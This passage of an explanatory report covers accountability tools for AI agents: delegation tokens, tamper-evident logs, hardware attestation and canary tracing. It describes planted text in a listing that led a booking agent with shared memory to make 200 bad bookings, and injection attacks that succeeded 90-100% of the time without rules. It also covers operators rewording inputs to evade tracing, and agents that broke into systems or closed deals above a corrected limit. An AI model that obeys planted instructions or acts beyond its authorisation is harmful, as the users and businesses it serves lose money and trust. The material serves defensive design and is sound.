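| Signed delegation | A particular user authorised this agent to do certain things | The business that receives the request, and later an investigator | The user, an identity service and the receiving business |
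| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed an entry since a certain time | Anyone with the log and an earlier fingerprint of it | The firm that keeps the log, and an outsider who keeps the fingerprint |
| Hardware attestation | Particular software ran on a protected computer | Users or auditors who know which software to expect | Chip makers, the cloud company, and the suppliers of the agent and model |

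### Whose agent is it, and what may it do?

A hotel that receives a booking from the travel company's servers can't tell what the customer allowed the agent to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes to solve this with three digital tokens. The tokens build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that already let people sign in to one service through another or give an app access to their calendar.

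The customer first signs in to an identity service, which issues a signed token about her. She then registers the agent with the same service, or the travel company's software does so in the background. A second token gives the agent a unique identifier and can describe its capabilities and limitations. Finally, she signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires. The delegation token can also specify where the hotel can check whether she has withdrawn permission. The hotel verifies all this before accepting the booking.

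With the identifier alone, a hotel could report or block a faulty agent, but it would not know whether any customer had agreed to the booking. The delegation token shows the hotel both that agreement and the agent's limits. An instruction in the agent's prompt would not show the hotel those limits.

One of South and colleagues' examples is a holiday booking. They would have a booking service store the user's card and enforce a spending limit, instead of having her type the card number into the conversation and tell the agent to keep to a budget. Ordinary code can reliably limit which accounts, files and sums an agent can use, but a task such as "find a quiet hotel" is much harder to turn into a rule. They suggest that a model translate the user's wishes into precise rules, which she then checks.

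Payment companies are building similar systems. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a user's signed mandate to the contents of a transaction, and Visa has a protocol that authenticates agents to merchants. The paper proposes a further check that reserves part of the user's total allowance before each action and then issues a single-use credential, so two simultaneous bookings could not both spend the same €1,000.

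An agent may also hand part of its task to another agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that cryptography can prevent the first agent from passing on more authority than it received, but the services the agents use still have to enforce the limits.

Agents also have to check their authority at the right moment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes a buyer who authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000. Partway through several days of negotiation, he realises he meant $10,000 and corrects the figure. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

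### A log that reveals changes

The travel company could alter its own log after the complaints arrived. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by giving every entry a fingerprint, a number calculated from that entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

In the simplified chain below, a code stands for the text of each entry. Multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the entry's code and keeping the last two digits gives the entry's fingerprint. The chain starts from zero. The last column shows what happens if the company later rewrites the first entry so that its code becomes 44.

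| Entry | Code | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the seller's line, 2 March | 31 | 31 | 44 |
| Load the note, 30 March | 58 | 75 | 66 |
| Book a prepaid room, 30 March | 12 | 37 | 74 |

The company changed only the first entry, but the last fingerprint went from 37 to 74. Real systems use much longer fingerprints, so that nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same fingerprint. The company could still rewrite an entry and recalculate everything after it without being detected, unless an outsider already had the 37. It would therefore have to send its latest fingerprint to somebody else regularly, such as to its insurer every evening.

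The insurer wouldn't need to see the log itself. The company could build the chain from fingerprints of its customers' messages, adding a random number to each message before fingerprinting it so that nobody could guess a short one. It could then delete the messages after a few weeks without breaking the chain, which would ease the conflict between privacy and keeping evidence.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the company wrote it, or that the company recorded everything. Reid and colleagues suggest that each organisation also sign the records of what its own agents did. They note that a signature does not prove that an action happened, only that the signer committed to the record's accuracy. Signatures from several companies would be more useful. If the listing service signed every listing it sent and the model provider signed every reply, the travel company could not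 invent a listing or a reply.

### Proving which software ran

A firm can also produce a misleading log by running different software from the version it showed its customers or auditors. Bodea and colleagues built Omega, a system that uses hardware to rule this out. It runs agents on AMD processors that encrypt a program's memory so the cloud company operating the computer cannot read it. It also uses Nvidia graphics processors that protect the model in a similar way.

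As the machine starts, Omega takes a fingerprint of each piece of software before loading it. The processor includes the starting fingerprint in a signed report, and the user compares the fingerprints with the values she expects before sending any private data. After each task, she receives a second report covering the agent, the model, her input, her rules and the result. Omega speeds this up by reusing its measurements of parts that have not changed.

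Omega also checks every tool call and every message to another agent against a set of rules that the agent cannot alter. A rule might allow one purchase per task or restrict emails to certain addresses. Bodea and colleagues tested five kinds of attack in which planted text told an agent to misuse its tools. The attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts without the rules, depending on the kind, and in none with them. But the researchers had written the rules with these attacks in mind, and one rule worked by asking the user for permission. Agents also sometimes failed to complete the task even when the rules blocked the attack. The best of the three models made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal use, but for 81% when under attack with the rules on.

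On average, Omega was 7% slower per step than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, a lighter way of separating programs. These figures exclude attestation, which took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, though Omega can reuse most of these results. Checking a rule took about 40 milliseconds. Someone booking a week in Lisbon would hardly notice these delays.

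The prototype, however, lacked the hardware barriers meant to keep agents away from the system's most trusted parts, and the tests ran without the verified start-up. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the barriers would add very little delay. Their design also doesn't defend against physical attacks or side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing.

Getting model providers to cooperate may be a bigger obstacle than speed. Omega has to run the model inside the protected system, and its tests used open-weight models. A company that rents a closed model would need the provider to offer similar proof from its own servers. Some suppliers are moving in this direction. Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, reports that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines controls on running agents with hardware monitoring,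 but the monitoring is optional.

### Tracing an agent through its model provider

All four techniques have to be in place before anything goes wrong. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the link emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations came together. The paper proposes a way to trace an agent without the cooperation of whoever runs it.

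The method uses canaries, which are distinctive signals hidden in something the agent is about to read. A victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. That body plants a canary, notes when the agent reads it and asks model providers to search their logs from a short period around that time. If a provider finds the canary in text sent to its model, it can identify the account that sent it.

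An unusual reference code is enough to find the session of an operator who isn't trying to hide. In the tests on conversations and hacking tasks, every planted code turned up in the right session. An operator who wants to hide can have software reword everything before the model sees it, which would destroy the code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested signals based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. Each signal is common, but the investigator secretly picks a combination of five, and the provider looks for sessions containing at least three or four of them.

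The tests covered three settings: 200,000 synthetic conversations, web pages like those an agent might collect, and an agent attempting 15 hacking challenges. In the table, "general rewording" means the operator paraphrases everything. "Targeted rewriting" means the operator knows the full list of possible signals and tries to remove them all.

| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found, general rewording | Found, targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
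|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In separate runs, evasion by targeted rewriting removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from conversations, and cut the hacking agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. A scammer could still accept the lost details, because the rewriting hid most of the conversation sessions.

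False matches are a serious problem for a busy provider. If there were 10,000 unrelated conversations during the search period, a rate of 1.5% would produce 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. For web pages, there would be 1,060 wrong matches. Requiring all five signals would reduce the web page matches to about 200, but the provider would then find only 86.3% of the marked pages. Chocron and colleagues treat the matches as a ranked list for someone to review, and no provider should suspend an account because of one match. A second round with new signals could shorten the list considerably if the same account had to match both times.

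Canaries might have helped Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer whom an agent attacked online. The agent was active on GitHub for days, so an authorised investigator could have posted a comment there containing a code (the canary) and asked the main model providers to search for it. The operator used several providers, but only the one handling that comment would have needed to find the code. The method fails if that provider has a zero retention agreement with the operator and so keeps no prompts to search, or if the code is posted after the agent has stopped reading.

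### Standards for agents that deal with strangers

Reid and colleagues sort agents by how much common authority exists over them. One organisation may govern all the agents in a system, several organisations may share a set of rules, or agents may interact on the open internet with no common rules.

Organisations that share rules can agree on a common system of identities and a tamper-evident log. Reid and colleagues also recommend agreeing on what terms such as "delivery" and "authorise payment" mean, because two agents can exchange valid messages but interpret them differently. Before a deal becomes binding, both agents would confirm its terms, and the people responsible would have some time to cancel. The organisations would also test their agents together and share incident reports. These measures are options, and the report gives little evidence of how well they work in combination.

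The travel company could write most of these measures into its contract with the listing service, but the sellers are closer to strangers. The main advice for dealing with strangers is to distrust what outside tools return and to remove or isolate any content that looks like an instruction. Such a filter might have missed the seller's line, which could pass for an ordinary recommendation.

On the open internet, nobody can issue identifiers to every agent. The closest comparison, according to Reid and colleagues, is Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues the free certificates that websites use for encrypted connections and became nearly universal as a result. Agents have no equivalent, so one person can pose as many people. Security researchers could link the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people.

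In the United States, NIST has begun work on standards for AI agents but has not yet set one for their identities. It started the year with its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. They asked the public, among other things, how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to link an agent's action to the human who authorised it.

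The project would begin with agents inside businesses, where a company can control both the agent and the systems it uses. It would leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later, so it would not at first help a website identify a stranger's agent. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November talk, reports that the proposal drew more than 600 responses and still describes the project as planned.

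Other NIST work has moved faster. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, the weakness that thieves exploited at Drift. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which recommends collecting and retaining evidence and coordinating with affected parties. These practices are voluntary and mainly intended for organisations that train or test very capable agents, although they may also apply to firms that deploy them. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, according to the official Doug Cossa, federal agencies also have no unified system for establishing the identity of their own agents.

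### Privacy, evasion and control of the registry

An identity service that verifies every token could track where each customer's agent goes. South and colleagues describe an alternative in which the user holds signed credentials and reveals only the part that a business needs. A hotel could confirm that the agent may spend €1,000 and that a registered company is responsible for it, without learning the customer's name before she arrives. Withdrawing such a credential is harder because no central service is connected to everyone who might rely on it. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly instead, but Reid and colleagues note that this works poorly for long-running agents.

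Linking every agent to a verified person would stop one person from posing as thousands. But it would expose people with good reasons for anonymity, such as an employee whose agent helps her publish a complaint about her employer. A pseudonym that a court can lift would be better for most purposes. Shambaugh, for example, needed a way to reach the operator, which does not require every agent to display its owner's name.

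Canary tracing is fairly close to that arrangement, because people don't have to identify themselves in advance and the search stays inside the model provider. However, an investigator could use the same method to unmask a scammer or the complaining employee. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept requests only from authorised parties, record those requests and review each match before acting. Much depends on who counts as authorised, because a government that pursues its critics would probably authorise itself to make requests.

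None of these techniques can force a user who runs an open-weight model on his own machine to cooperate. He can refuse an identifier, leave attestation off and write whatever he likes in his log. Canaries don't help, because there is no model provider to search for them. Websites could turn away agents without credentials, but an undeclared agent can use the pages meant for people, and capable agents increasingly defeat CAPTCHAs. Credentials would be easier to enforce for payments than for browsing, since a payment usually goes through a company that can refuse it.

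Whoever issues credentials also gains power over everyone who needs them. For example, a large online shop that ran the main registry of agents could delay or cancel the registration of a rival's shopping agent and say that it was protecting customers. The rival would then lose access to every other website that relied on the registry. Incompatible standards from Microsoft, Amazon and Google could also tie firms to one supplier. An independent registry that accepted anyone who met a published standard would be safer, particularly if agents could choose between several. Hardware attestation has a similar weakness, because users have to trust chip makers to say which machines are genuine.

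### The 200 bookings with perfect records

Suppose all the parties had used these techniques from the start. Each customer signed a delegation up to her payment limit, and the agent had an identifier. The listing service signed the listing it sent on 2 March, and the model provider signed the reply that asked to save the seller's line. The travel company kept a hash chain and sent its insurer a fingerprint every evening. Attestation confirmed which version of the agent software was running.

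An investigator could then trace a bad booking to the listing with little basis for dispute. The loss of the model provider's copy on 1 April would no longer matter, because the travel company would have a signed one. The listing service couldn't deny sending the line, and the travel company couldn't deny storing it.

But the same 200 customers would have lost their money. The agent was properly registered, stayed within its authority and ran exactly the software the travel company intended, including a memory that all customers shared. The signed delegations might help the travel company by proving that the customers had authorised payments of that size. A delegation limited to refundable rooms could have prevented the bookings, but the customers would have had to think of that restriction, or the travel company would have had to make it the default.

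The records also would not show who ought to have acted. If the travel company had promised its customers to review every new note within a day, it would be mainly at fault. If it had instead paid the listing service to remove text aimed at agents, and had good reason to rely on that, the listing service would be mainly at fault. The log entries and signatures could be identical in both cases, so an investigator would have to read the contracts to tell them apart.

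Software can help enforce the duty once the travel company, a contract or a regulator has assigned it to a named employee. For example, the shared memory could be set to load a note only after that employee had signed it. The seller's line would then have stayed out of use, or the log would identify the employee who approved it, who could be asked why.
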